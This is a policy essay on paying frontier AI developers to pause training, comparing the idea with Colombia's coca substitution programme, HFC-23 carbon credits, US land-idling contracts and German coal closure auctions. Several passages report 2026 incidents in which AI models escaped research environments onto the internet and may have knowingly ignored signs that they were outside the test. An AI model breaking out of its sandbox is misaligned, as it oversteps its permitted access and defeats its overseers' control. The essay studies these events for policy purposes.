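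The companies' public statements were a poor guide to who was slowing down. In mid-August, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were good enough for it to continue, which Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted with OpenAI's caution. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed its own halt. An official who used press statements to estimate what each company would do unpaid would have been wrong about Anthropic.

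### Promises to pause later

A developer can also promise to pause if a particular danger appears. The most detailed plan of this kind is *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, which the Centre for the Governance of AI published in 2023. Developers would test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help build biological weapons. If a model failed, its developer would stop training it, halt work on similar models, restrict access to those already in use, and hold back related research. Other developers would hear of the result and do the same. They would all resume only after researchers had analysed the capability and the models had met a safety threshold.

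In the loosest version, only public pressure holds developers to the pause. Stricter versions rely on an agreement among developers, a shared auditor who tests everyone's models, or a law. Alaga and Schuett do not say how dangerous a capability must be to trigger a pause, or how similar two models must be for the pause to cover both. A lawyer drafting a paid contract would have to settle both questions. Alaga and Schuett also see antitrust law as a serious obstacle, and it is the basis of the September 2026 lawsuit over pacing.

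The scheme was designed for events like OpenAI's discovery about Astra. It would have required Anthropic and Google to check whether their own models were similar and, if so, to stop work on them. Because nothing required them to do this, the discovery led to a delay only at OpenAI.

If a government paid a developer to pause whenever its model failed a test, the developer would have less reason to make the model pass. Alaga and Schuett repeat two cheaper suggestions from earlier researchers, that developers plan other uses for the chips a pause would leave idle and that they avoid promising release dates. Both would reduce the cost of a pause, and therefore what a government would have to pay.

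Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it rolled that commitment back in February 2026, Axios reported. It reasoned that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while less careful ones continued, the world might end up less safe. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of the race gives this some support, since a leader that loses its lead has more reason to cut corners. But the episode also shows how weak a company's promise to itself is, because Anthropic could withdraw its commitment on its own, which it could not do with a contract it had signed with a government.

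The July 2026 open letter "Pacing the Frontier", from employees of frontier developers, did not commit its signatories to anything so definite. It had 1,134 signatures at its launch, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026). Peter Wildeford, a policy specialist who had talked to many of the signatories, said that they wanted the option of a pause, with a third party to support it (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

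OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had helped shape the wording and that he had talked to White House officials about the need for pacing, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In June, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause.

Amodei's September essay was more specific, proposing that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate across borders. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did. Altman promised to match it and Elon Musk agreed with Amodei, the news agency ANI reported. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry had no need to slow down together, according to ETV Bharat. On the day he signed the White House accord on safety audits, President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated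 Press reported. The only step any company promised to take alone was therefore to admit outside evaluators, which would not slow AI development, though the evaluators could later check whether a paid pause was real.

A forum post, *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, suggests a commitment that needs much less inspection. Each developer would wait a minimum time between major releases, and the wait would grow after each release by, for example, two weeks, up to a ceiling of perhaps 12 or 24 weeks. The post puts the current gap between frontier releases at four to six weeks, so a 12-week ceiling would double or triple it. Anyone can see when a company releases a model, and if one company cheated, the others could shorten their own gaps.

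This plan is weak because it regulates only releases. The escapes of 2026 happened while companies were training and testing models. A company could also keep to the timetable while training more powerful models in private. If a government based its payments on release dates, it would be paying for later products, with no assurance that research would slow.

### Would the money have bought anything?

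These halts can make payment seem unnecessary. Two fierce competitors stopped valuable work while preparing to go public, even though in the simplest version of the prisoner's dilemma neither would stop alone. Anthropic continued to halt work after dropping its promise to pause, so the promise can't have been the main reason. Both companies seem to have stopped because they saw a danger they wanted to fix.

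If AI developers would pause again without payment, some of the money spent on a paid pause would be wasted. OpenAI's two halts came to 25 days. If a government had paid OpenAI for a six-month pause covering the same period, up to 14 percent of the fee would have paid for days when OpenAI was stopping anyway. If the contract had instead bought 30 days, and OpenAI had counted its own 25 days towards them, the wasted share could have reached 83 percent. These are upper limits, because the first halt covered only part of OpenAI's training. Still, the shorter the pause a government buys, the more likely it is to pay for something the developer would have done without payment.

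Payment might even have delayed the halts. OpenAI restricted its models immediately after the July incident, but a company that expected a fee for stopping might wait until it had signed a contract. Its lawyers might also advise against any unpaid halt that could lower its baseline.

But the halts were also short, and the companies chose what to stop and when to restart. They were mostly repairs. A company can fix a security flaw in days or weeks, and has its own reasons to do so, including its reputation and the risk of lawsuits. Advocates of a long pause want time for a different kind of work, such as finding out why a model would try to exploit the flaw.

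When Anthropic reported that it had resumed most of its training, it had not yet established how far its models had known they were on the real internet, or whether they had knowingly ignored the signs. It thought faulty training environments were only part of the cause. Restarting once it had better monitoring was reasonable if the aim was to prevent another break-in. Someone who wanted to understand the models' behaviour before training stronger ones would have waited longer, and Anthropic would have borne the cost of waiting while its rivals carried on.

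OpenAI's experience is a reason to doubt that companies can judge for themselves when to restart. During the summer halt, it attacked its own research environments to look for weaknesses, then restarted its largest run on 28 August. About three weeks later, a model got onto the internet through a configuration error, and the next round of testing found further ways out. OpenAI might have missed these flaws even with a longer halt. An outside reviewer with the power to delay the restart might have asked for harder tests, and would cost far less than a developer's lost growth.

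These halts show that developers will sometimes stop without payment. We can't infer from them what either company would charge for a six-month pause, since a developer may give up two weeks to avoid another scandal and still demand billions for the other 24. The halts also followed problems that could hurt the companies themselves, and nothing in 2026 tested whether developers would stop for a danger that fell mostly on other people. We also don't know how often companies halted training in secret, or noticed a danger and kept training.

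A contract could try to pay only for the time after the developer would otherwise have resumed training, leaving it to carry out its own repairs unpaid. The developer would have a reason to declare its repairs finished early, so an outside evaluator would need to confirm that they were complete before the fee began. Officials could also start collecting evidence now by asking every frontier developer to report when it halts training, what it stops and why it restarts. A year or two of such reports, gathered before anyone proposes payment, would give officials a better baseline than the developers' own forecasts.

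## Payments that increased the harm: coca in Colombia and HFC-23 gas

Governments need to collect those records early because the prospect of payment can lead people to do more of what the payment is meant to reduce, at least for a time. In Colombia, farmers planted more coca after hearing that the government would help coca growers switch to other crops. Chemical plants produced more HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, because they could earn carbon credits by destroying it.

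### Coca planted in hope of a payment

On 16 May 2014, negotiators for the Colombian government and the FARC, the country's largest guerrilla group, announced part of a future peace deal. Once the war was over, the government would help poor communities replace coca, the raw material of cocaine, with legal crops. The announcement promised "material" conditions for the growers' well-being but gave few details, and many farmers took the promise to mean cash.

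The government's negotiators saw the problem and resisted any mention of individual payments for the rest of the talks. The final agreement of November 2016 did not include them. But in May 2017, *Decreto-Ley 896 de 2017* (Presidencia de la República, 2017) created a substitution programme that did pay growers cash, so farmers who had planted coca in the hope of payment had guessed right. Coca covered 48,189 hectares of Colombia in 2013 and 171,494 in 2017, according to Marin, Fernandez and colleagues (2025).

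*The Rise and Persistence of Illegal Crops* (Mejía, Prem and Vargas, 2019) examines how much the announcement contributed, using the UN's satellite estimates of coca in about 1,100 municipalities from 2011 to 2018. The whole country heard the announcement at once, so no region could serve as an unaffected comparison. The paper therefore compares places where farmers had more reason to respond with places where they had less.

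They measured that reason in two ways. One was how well coca grows in a municipality, using an index based on altitude, soil, rainfall and a survey of 1,678 coca farmers. The other was the chance that the programme would come there, which they predicted from poverty and past coca growing, because the announcement had mentioned both. In simplified form, they estimated

$$y_{mt} = \alpha_m + \lambda_{dt} + \beta\,(A_t \times T_m) + \varepsilon_{mt}$$

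Here $y_{mt}$ is the hectares of coca per 1,000 hectares of land in municipality $m$ in year $t$. The term $\alpha_m$ removes permanent differences between municipalities, and $\lambda_{dt}$ removes anything that affected a whole department (the Colombian equivalent of a US state) in a given year. $A_t$ is 0 before the announcement and 1 after it, $T_m$ is one of the two measures, and $\varepsilon_{mt}$ is whatever the model leaves unexplained. The coefficient of interest, $\beta$, measures how much more coca spread after the announcement where farmers had more to gain.

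In a municipality one standard deviation more suitable for coca than average, the announcement added 0.30 hectares of coca per 1,000. This was slightly more than the average municipality had grown before, so planting roughly doubled. Where the predicted chance of joining the programme was 5.5 percent instead of the average 5 percent, coca rose by 0.14 hectares per 1,000, about half the earlier average. Farmers could not have detected a difference of half a percentage point, so this measure is safer to read as a ranking of municipalities than as odds that farmers acted on.

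Before the announcement, coca had followed similar trends in the places that Mejía and colleagues compared. A gap opened between them in 2014 and widened every year, and its growth slowed only in 2018. *Incentives war* (Gelvez and Angarita Serrano, 2024) also found that the announcement increased planting.

Many politicians in Bogotá and Washington blamed the surge on Colombia's decision in 2015 to stop spraying coca from the air with the herbicide glyphosate, because of evidence linking it to cancer. But the gap between municipalities had opened the year before, and when Mejía and colleagues allowed for how heavily each municipality had been sprayed, their estimates barely changed. Coca also spread in national parks and other protected areas, where spraying had never been allowed. It rose there by 72 percent for each standard deviation of suitability, compared with 152 percent elsewhere.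 Park rangers report illegal activity in these areas, which may explain the smaller increase.

Another theory was that the FARC had told farmers in its territory to plant coca and collect the benefits later. Allowing for the FARC's presence made little difference to the estimates either. *Peace Dividends* (2023) found that after the ceasefire, FARC areas were no more likely to grow coca than areas of the ELN, a rival guerrilla group.

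Two economic explanations are harder to rule out. Juan Manuel Santos, who was president at the time of the announcement, admitted in 2019 that it had created a "perverse stimulus". But *Good incentives, bad timing* (Mejía, Prem and Vargas, 2019) recounts that he also blamed a weaker peso, which made drug exports more profitable, and a fall in the price of gold, which made illegal mining a less attractive alternative. Farmers would probably respond to both most strongly where coca grows well, which is also where the announcement should have had the most effect. The study therefore gives good evidence that the announcement increased planting, but its estimate of the increase could include some of the effects of the weaker peso and cheaper gold.

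The programme worked much better once it started. By mid-2019, more than 100,000 families had joined and removed over 30,000 hectares of coca, and very few had replanted. *One step ahead of the law* (Ladino, Saavedra and Wiesner, 2021) compared one-kilometre squares of land to find the net effect. Families in the programme grew less coca, and so did their neighbours. But the planting that followed the announcement halved the programme's effectiveness, and the policy left the country with more coca than it would have had otherwise. Farmers everywhere had heard the promise, but the government was too weak to deliver the programme in every region.

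The new coca also attracted armed groups that had no part in the deal. Planting increased more where armed groups had been active before the announcement. Between 2013 and 2018, attacks by groups other than the FARC became more common in the municipalities best suited to coca. Mejía and colleagues think these groups kept the boom going because they wanted the drug money.

### Waste gas made for its credits

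The HFC-23 payments came through the Clean Development Mechanism, part of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Projects that cut greenhouse gas emissions in developing countries could sell credits to polluters in rich countries, who used them to meet their own targets. Each credit represented a cut of one tonne of carbon dioxide, or of the amount of another gas that causes the same warming.

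HFC-23 is an unwanted by-product of HCFC-22, a refrigerant. The scheme counted one tonne of it as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a plant that burned its HFC-23 earned roughly

$$\text{credits} = 11{,}700 \times w \times Q$$

where $Q$ is the tonnes of refrigerant the plant makes and $w$ is the waste rate, the tonnes of HFC-23 that come with each tonne of refrigerant. A plant making 10,000 tonnes with a waste rate of 1.5 percent would earn about 1.8 million credits a year. At 3 percent it would earn 3.5 million. How a plant is equipped and run strongly affects $w$, so managers could earn more by letting the process become less efficient.

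According to the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA, 2010), a campaign group, destroying the gas cost about €0.17 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, and the credits could sell for up to 70 times as much, about €12. At those prices, the plant with the higher waste rate would spend about €600,000 a year on destruction and receive about €42 million. Carbon Market Watch's *HFC-23 Offsets in the Context of the EU Emissions Trading Scheme* (2010) estimated that some plants made up to five times as much profit from credits as from selling the refrigerant.

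Credits for gas that would never have existed without the scheme increased total emissions, even though the gas was burned, because each credit allowed its buyer to emit another tonne. The refrigerant itself also warms the climate and damages the ozone layer.

Officials had foreseen some of this, so the rules used a plant's past records to limit the output and waste rate on which it could claim credits. Doubts remained about whether the projects cut emissions as much as they claimed. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Calel 2011) traces these doubts to work by the legal scholar Michael Wara in 2007. *Measuring the Clean Development Mechanism's Performance and Potential* (Wara 2008) then examined HFC-23 projects as part of a review of the whole market. Wara had already suggested restricting that market to carbon dioxide.

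The plants' monitoring data later supported these doubts. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) found that plants made significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for it. If the waste rate had depended only on the chemistry, the availability of credits should not have affected it. EIA also found that plants' output closely matched the amount eligible for credits, so the limits had become production targets.

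The net damage is disputed. Munnings, Leard and Bento estimate that real cuts for which the plants received no credit almost offset the excess credits. If so, the scheme as a whole did much less harm to the climate than the gaming alone would have done, though buyers still paid far more than the cuts cost to make.

Russian plants earned credits under a sister scheme, Joint Implementation. Schneider and Anja Kollmuss found in 2015 that all the Russian projects that destroyed HFC-23 or sulphur hexafluoride, another powerful greenhouse gas, raised their waste to unprecedented levels once producing more could earn them more credits. Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015) reports that the plants did not make correspondingly more of their main product. The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like ‘printing money’* reports that Kollmuss said the researchers could not prove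 fraud, and that a Russian carbon-market expert rejected their findings.

Oversight was weak partly because national governments supervised 97 percent of Joint Implementation projects themselves, according to Climate Home News' *Russia, Ukraine dodgy carbon offsets cost the climate*. A government has little reason to challenge claims that bring its own companies foreign money.

The UN suspended its method for calculating HFC-23 credits in 2010, after campaigners complained and its own experts confirmed major loopholes. Those experts proposed a stricter version the next year (Carbon Market Watch, 2011). The EU, the main buyer, stopped accepting the credits in 2013. According to Demos, a US think tank, some manufacturers had threatened to release the gas if the payments ended. Releasing it was legal in China and India at the time.

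Atmospheric measurements later showed that global HFC-23 emissions reached about 16,000 tonnes in 2018, then the highest on record, although China and India had reported destroying nearly all of theirs. These measurements can't isolate the effect of the credits, because many plants never joined the scheme and the record came years after the EU had stopped buying credits. Still, the mismatch is a reason for a government to check what recipients report against evidence that the recipients don't control.

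### How AI developers could respond

Colombian farmers planted coca to get into a programme that did not yet exist, which economists call an anticipation effect. The chemical plants, already in their scheme, made extra waste to increase each payment, which is baseline inflation. A paid pause could suffer from both problems.

Suppose Congress announces in January that, starting in July, it will pay any company training a model above a certain size to stop. A start-up that had planned a smaller model could rent enough chips to cross the threshold, announce a large training run and collect the payment in July. An established developer could start its next run early to qualify. If the contract let companies keep selling finished models, as most proposals would, developers would also rush to finish new ones before the deadline.

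This could do more lasting damage than the extra coca. A farmer who joins the programme pulls up the bushes, but a developer that stops in July still has the model it trained in the spring and can resume from it. If Congress announced the payments but never approved the money, which can easily happen, developers would have sped up without ever pausing. Colombia had a similar problem in the regions its programme never reached.

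Baseline inflation would affect the size of the fee. Suppose a government pays a developer $10,000 for each chip that it keeps out of training for six months. The fee is

$$\text{fee} = \$10{,}000 \times (B - A)$$

where $B$ is the baseline number of training chips and $A$ is the number the developer actually uses. The true baseline is 120,000 chips, but the developer says that its next model needs 200,000.

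| What the developer does | Fee with the true baseline | Fee with the inflated baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts training to 60,000 chips | $600 million | $1.4 billion |
| Trains on 120,000 chips, as it always planned | Nothing | $800 million |

The exaggeration is worth $800 million in either case, and in the second row the government pays the whole sum for no delay. The developer could exaggerate without lying outright, because companies often plan for several possible sizes of model and it could submit the largest plan.

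Officials could set the baseline from the chips that the developer used in the previous six months instead of from its plans. But a developer that knows this in advance can run more training to raise the baseline. Renting a chip at $2 an hour costs about $8,800 for six months, and each extra chip in the baseline would later earn $10,000. Adding 80,000 chips would bring a profit of nearly $100 million, plus whatever the developer learned from the training. If the government renewed the contract for another six months on the same baseline, each chip would earn $20,000 in total. Paying for an exaggerated plan wastes public money, but paying for past use would also lead the developer to train more.

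### Remedies and their limits

The simplest defence against a rush to qualify is to set a cut-off date before the announcement. The Colombian government could have done this by limiting payments to fields where the UN's satellite images showed coca at the end of 2013. The programme eventually excluded families that had planted coca after 10 July 2016, but by that date farmers had had more than two years to respond. Mejía and colleagues recommend measuring the crop in small areas before promising anything, and attaching conditions to the payments.

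For AI, the cut-off date would have to be earlier than a government might expect, because bills take months to pass, companies follow them closely, and the debate over slowing AI is already public. But developers are growing so fast that an early date would underpay them. A company that had doubled its training since the cut-off would be paid for only half of what it gave up, so the developers that had sped up most would be the least likely to sign. A strict date would also exclude newcomers, who could keep training, a form of leakage.

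Audited records of past computing would make it harder for a developer to invent a baseline. Cloud bills, chip purchases and electricity use are all evidence of how much computing it did, though an auditor would still need internal logs to separate training from inference. But the HFC-23 rules also relied on past records, and plants adjusted their production to earn the maximum payment. Past use works best as a baseline when it comes from a period before anyone expected to be paid for it.

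Schneider proposed judging every HFC-23 plant against an ambitious common benchmark instead of its own history. A plant that produced more of the gas than the benchmark would get nothing for the excess. This is harder with AI developers because there are so few of them. If officials averaged the training compute of three developers, each would still control a third of its own benchmark, and all three would benefit from a higher one.

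Another remedy is to pay plants only what it costs them to stop the emissions, so that they gain nothing by making more waste gas. EIA (2010) estimated that destroying HFC-23 across the developing world would cost $60 million a year, for a cut equivalent to 300 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Buying the same cut through the carbon market, at €12 a credit, would cost €3.6 billion. NRDC's *Making Climate Change and Ozone Treaties Work Together to Curb HFC-23* also called for an end to overpayment, with help from the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

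A government could likewise reimburse an AI developer for idle chips and the salaries of idle researchers. It could check these costs against invoices, which is much easier than checking a forecast. But if Anthropic paused alone, it would mostly lose future growth and market position, neither of which can be checked against invoices. Reimbursing costs would therefore work mainly for a joint pause, in which developers don't lose customers to each other.

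The small number of frontier developers makes a rush of new entrants much less likely than in Colombia, where any farmer with suitable land could plant coca. Frontier training costs billions of dollars, and few start-ups could raise that much in the hope of a government payment. Officials could also name the eligible companies in advance instead of setting a threshold that others might try to cross. A low threshold would make a rush more likely again, because many more companies can train models somewhat behind the frontier.

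Having few recipients does much less to prevent inflated baselines. According to Demos, 19 refrigerant plants earned 46 percent of the credits issued under the Clean Development Mechanism, and regulators still took years to act on the loopholes. Economists could detect the effect of Colombia's announcement because they had about 1,100 municipalities to compare. With a handful of AI developers, all hearing the news on the same day, officials would have no such comparison and would have to work out from each company's internal records what it had planned to train.

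## Paying farmers to leave land idle

The United States has paid farmers to leave land idle since the 1980s, under contracts that fix the field, the rent and the term in advance, whereas Colombia promised its farmers money before deciding who would qualify. Even so, the US programme has two weaknesses that a paid AI pause would share. Farmers can plough other land instead, and they can plough the idled land again when the contract ends.

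### How the programme works

The US Congress created the Conservation Reserve Program in 1985, mainly to control soil erosion and possibly also to steady crop prices by taking poor land out of production (USDA, 2026). Landowners agree to stop growing crops on a field for 10 to 15 years and to plant lasting cover, such as grass or trees. In return, the government pays them a yearly rent and part of the planting cost.

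In the "general" sign-up, owners across the country compete to enter their land. The government sets a maximum rent for each type of soil and ranks owners' offers on an index of environmental benefits. An owner can move up the ranking by accepting less than the maximum rent or by planting cover that suits wildlife. In the 2025 round, owners offered 261,359 acres and the government found 203,283 acceptable, at an average of $59.06 an acre, according to the Farm Service Agency's *Conservation Update* (2026). Land with a high environmental priority, such as wetlands and strips along rivers, can join without competing, usually at a higher rent.

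The Farm Service Agency's *Conservation Reserve Program Monthly Summary* (2026) gives these figures for May 2026:

| Type of contract | Acres | Yearly rent | Average rent per acre |
|---|---|---|---|
| General (competitive) | 7.6 million | $438 million | $57.63 |
| Continuous (no competition) | 8.3 million | $1,238 million | $148.93 |
| Grassland | 10.3 million | $161 million | $15.68 |
| Total | 26.2 million | $1,837 million | $70.20 |

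Ranchers can keep grazing animals under a grassland contract, so only about 16 million acres are idle in the ordinary sense. Congress caps the programme at 27 million acres. In 2026 owners offered nearly 2.5 million acres, but the government had room for only 2.2 million.

The government turns some owners down, so researchers can see what happens to land when no one is paid to idle it. Owners later grew crops on 46 percent of the land rejected in 2016, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Crops account for 46 percent of subsequent land use in fields rejected*. If the accepted fields were similar, the rent kept crops off only about half of them, but they may have differed, so the true share is uncertain. An older estimate that Hellerstein cites in *USDA Land Retirement Programs* is much more favourable, with only about 8 percent of the enrolled land expected to have left production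 anyway. Officials could hardly run the same check on AI developers, because there are only a handful of them.

### Ploughing somewhere else

Farm economists call leakage "slippage". Retiring land shrinks the harvest and raises crop prices, which can encourage farmers outside the programme to plough up pasture. A farmer who retires one field may also use the spare machinery and time to farm another.

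In 2000 the economist JunJie Wu estimated that farmers in the central United States brought about 21 acres of new land into production for every 100 that the programme retired, as Hellerstein reports. Wu also estimated that the new ploughing cancelled only 9 percent of the programme's reduction in water erosion and 14 percent of its reduction in wind erosion.

Roberts and Bucholtz (2005), in *Slippage in the Conservation Reserve Program or Spurious Correlation?*, reproduced Wu's result but doubted that the programme had caused the ploughing. Where much of the land is barely worth farming, owners may be more likely both to enrol fields and to move other fields in and out of crops, so the two would rise together even if neither caused the other. Roberts and Bucholtz also argued that Wu's comparison between regions could not measure the effect of crop prices, because a price rise reaches every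 region at about the same time. After correcting for these and other problems, they found "no convincing evidence of slippage".

Wu (2005), in *Slippage Effects of the Conservation Reserve Program*, replied that their explanation did not fit the programme's rules or data, and that statistical tests gave no reason to abandon his approach. Roberts and Bucholtz (2006) responded that Wu's test was uninformative because it relied on how easily the soil erodes, which they thought was correlated with unmeasured influences on farmers' decisions.

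Later work suggests that slippage exists but is smaller than Wu estimated. Fleming (2010) used satellite images of 1,053 counties and found less slippage than Wu had. Uchida's *Evaluation of the Conservation Reserve Program* followed individual farms through the agricultural census and found that the average farmer who enrolled only part of a farm responded by converting 25 percent of the farm's uncultivated land to crops.

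### Where AI work would go

AI development could leak in both ways. If a paused developer gives up its short-term chip rentals, those chips become cheaper and easier to find for developers that have not signed. The paused company's researchers could also turn to work the contract doesn't cover, such as smaller models or algorithms that get more from the same chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a review of a 2023 debate about pausing AI, points out that training methods become more efficient every year. A limit on chips alone therefore weakens over time.

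Work can also move to a contractor. The AI Futures Project warns that a developer allowed only to serve customers could have an outside company use its models to produce training data and send it back. The group would forbid developers to buy AI-generated data or to train on their customers' data. Uchida's finding about part-enrolled farms supports a contract that covers all of a developer's computing and any work others do for it.

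Wu estimated that slippage undid a smaller share of the environmental benefit than of the retired acreage. With AI, slippage could undo a larger share of the safety benefit than of the reduction in work, because the companies that care most about safety are also the most likely to obey a pause, as Astral Codex Ten notes, leaving the remaining work to less careful developers. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who took part in the debate, expected the least cautious researchers to join companies in countries without a pause, and illegal developers to rent computing abroad. Paying a company gives it less reason to cheat, but doesn't stop its researchers from leaving to work elsewhere unless the contract also covers staff.

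The most common objection to a pause in the US alone concerns China. The AI Futures Project thinks China would need a year to catch up after a US halt, which is longer than the American lead of about four to eight months that the group estimated in August 2026. Catching up would take longer than the lead because Chinese developers learn a great deal from American ones. They use algorithms that US companies discovered, and they "distil" US models, which means training their own models on the answers of stronger ones. If the best American models stopped improving, Chinese developers would have less to copy.

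The more China relies on this copying, the less of its lead the US would lose in a pause. Suppose the lead is six months. If Chinese developers could keep up their present speed without copying, a six-month American pause would erase it. If they could move at only half that speed, they would need 12 months to close the gap, and the same pause would shorten the lead by three months. They would probably move faster than that at first, while they could still learn from existing American models.

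Astral Codex Ten sets out the opposing view that a pause China ignored would leave the US where it was while China caught up. Belrose also expected governments outside the pause to spend more on AI while they had a chance to get ahead. If China did so, a year would be too generous an estimate. That figure is a judgement by a group that favours slowing down, and nobody can test it without a halt.

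The AI Futures Project replies that the US could speed up again if China came close to overtaking it. A paid contract would need a clause letting the government end the pause early if that happened. The group also argues that racing adds less to the US lead than it seems to, because US companies cannot yet keep a determined foreign government from stealing their models. If they slowed down while improving their security, the US might even end up further ahead. A contract could require those security improvements during the pause.

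### When the contract ends

The Conservation Reserve Program peaked at more than 36 million acres in 2007, according to DTN's *USDA Wraps Up Competitive CRP Signup* (2026). Congress then lowered the acreage cap, and almost 13 million acres left the programme from 2008, as Bigelow and Hellerstein (2020) report in *In Recent Years, Most Expiring Land in the Conservation Reserve Program Returned*.

Government researchers tracked 7.6 million acres whose Conservation Reserve Program (CRP) contracts expired between 2013 and 2016. Owners re-enrolled about 36 percent of this land. They put nearly 80 percent of the rest into some kind of crop production, according to Western Livestock Journal's *Expiring CRP acreage varied with its conservation practice* (2020), so about half of all the expiring land went back to crops. *The fate of land in expiring Conservation Reserve Program contracts, 2013-16*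 reports that prices were relatively high for part of this period and that owners had few chances to re-enroll. Some owners who left might therefore have stayed if they could.

According to FERN, a news service that covers food and farming, owners are more likely to return land to crops when crop prices are high, and Congress adjusts the programme's limit in response to prices and demand for cropland. The programme is therefore hardest to sustain when ploughing is most profitable. A paid AI pause would have the same problem at renewal. A pause costs a developer more when its sales would have grown faster. If demand for AI rose sharply during the first contract, the second would cost far more, just as developers became able to build stronger models.

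Jacobson (2013) points out that if years of conservation change the land or its owner, they may also change how the owner uses the land after the contract ends. Better soil, for example, would make farming more attractive. A paused AI developer could likewise resume work with more chips, because chipmakers would keep making them during the pause.

This table illustrates the compute overhang for a hypothetical developer whose training capacity doubles every six months and who uses all of that capacity for each new model. A 12-month pause begins just after the developer trains the first model in the table.

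| Month | Chips available | Chips used without a pause | Chips used with a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 6 | 200,000 | 200,000 | None |
| 12 | 400,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 |

With a pause, the developer makes one fourfold jump in the computing used to train its models instead of two doublings, so it can't study a middle model before it trains the largest. If training methods also became twice as efficient during the year, the jump would be equivalent to an eightfold increase in computing.

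The pause in this example removes the middle model but doesn't delay the largest one. In practice the developer would probably be somewhat behind, because it wouldn't have learned from training the middle model, and because investors might have paid for fewer chips if they had known a pause was coming.

This is the main reason some people who fear AI oppose a pause. Gradual progress lets researchers find and correct faults in fairly simple systems before they build stronger ones. A sudden jump gives them less chance to do so, and a longer pause could make the jump larger. According to Astral Codex Ten, Matthew Barnett warned that a temporary pause might drag on indefinitely and then collapse.

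One remedy is to limit hardware as well. If the developer could not add training chips during the pause, it would still have 100,000 at month 12. But the government might then have to pay for chips the developer had already ordered, and other companies might buy the chips the developer gave up.

Lifting the limit in stages costs less. The contract could allow the developer 200,000 chips at month 12 and 400,000 at month 18. That would bring back the middle model and delay the largest one by six months, whereas the original pause delayed nothing. Belrose doubted that governments would manage this, because progress in other countries would pressure them to lift a pause quickly. The developer would also have little reason to respect the last stage once it had been paid in full, so the government should hold back a good part of the fee until then.

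Developers could also use the chips to serve customers during the pause, as the AI Futures Project proposes. They would then lose income by moving the chips back to training, which gives them a reason to do so slowly. But the chips would still be available for training, and the income would help pay for more. If being first with the next model were valuable enough, a developer might turn customers away for a few months. Serving customers therefore lowers the cost of a pause more reliably than it prevents a jump in training when the pause ends, so the contract would still need stages.

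### What idleness does for a field

A more basic problem with the farming comparison is that a field benefits from lying idle under grass, while stopping a training run makes no existing model safer. The grass roots hold soil that would otherwise have washed or blown away, and much of that soil is still there when the farmer ploughs again. Stopping a training run only delays a new danger, so any lasting gain depends on what people do with the time, such as safety research or better security.

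A government might therefore get more from a pause at some times than at others. Safety researchers learn more from advanced models, so Astral Codex Ten describes a "surgical" pause that would start just before AI became dangerous and last slightly less than the lead over the nearest rival. But nobody knows exactly when AI will become dangerous or how long the lead is.

The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should begin around the time when a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. Some of them think starting now would clearly be good, while others expect little or no benefit. If they are right that China would catch up in about a year, a government that acted alone and paid for a long pause in 2027 might have no lead left to use in 2030.

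## Germany's coal and nuclear closures: setting the price and the duty to compensate

When a government asks a company to shut a power station or stop training a model, it has no market price to compare its offer with, and only the company knows what it would lose. Germany faced this problem in 2020, when its parliament passed a law to end coal power by 2038. Under that law, owners of hard-coal plants bid against each other for closure payments, while the main owners of plants that burn lignite, a soft brown coal, negotiated theirs.

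### Bidding to close

Germany held reverse auctions to close hard coal plants. Owners submitted sealed bids stating the lowest payment they would accept, in euros per megawatt of capacity, and winners received what they had bid. Srivastav and Zaehringer (2024), in *The Economics of Coal Phaseouts*, describe three rules that discouraged owners from holding out for more. The maximum bid fell over time, the oldest plant had to close unpaid if a round drew too few bids, and from 2027 the government could order any plant to close without compensation.

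In the first coal closure auction run by the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, the average winning bid was €66,259 per MW, well below the ceiling of €165,000, according to Frontier Economics' *Modern coal plants are top of the list to be shut down*. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of second coal phase-out tendering process* (2021) reports that the second round also drew more bids than the government needed. Competition declined after that round.

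| Round | Response | Winning bids per MW |
|---|---|---|
| First, 2020 | More bids than needed | €66,259 on average |
| Second, 2021 | More bids than needed; 1,514 MW won | All well below the ceiling |
| Third, 2021 | Too few bids | €0 to €155,000, €102,799 on average |
| Seventh and last, 2023 | Too few bids; about 280 MW won of 542 MW sought | €45,000 to €85,000 |

In the third round the highest bidders won for the first time, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of third coal phase-out tendering process* (2021). An owner that expects too few bids can ask for the maximum price. Frontier Economics' *How (not) to auction the phase-out of coal* reports that three of the four rounds from the third to the sixth drew too few bids. In the last round every bidder won, but none received more than €85,000 per MW, according to Clean Energy Wire. By then the falling price ceiling was limiting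 payments more than competition was.

The threat of unpaid closure also lowers bids, because it shortens the period for which an owner can claim lost profits. If a plant earns $\pi$ per MW each year and its owner expects an unpaid closure order in $T$ years, then, ignoring interest and the costs of closing,

$$\text{lowest acceptable payment} = \pi \times T$$

If a plant earned €20,000 per MW a year, an owner who expected in 2021 to run it until 2038 would want €340,000 per MW to close at once. An owner who expected to be ordered to close without payment in 2027 would settle for €120,000 per MW. Such an order was a real threat, since the regulator announced after the last auction that it would order the remaining plants to close, oldest first and without payment, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of final coal phase-out tendering process* (2023).

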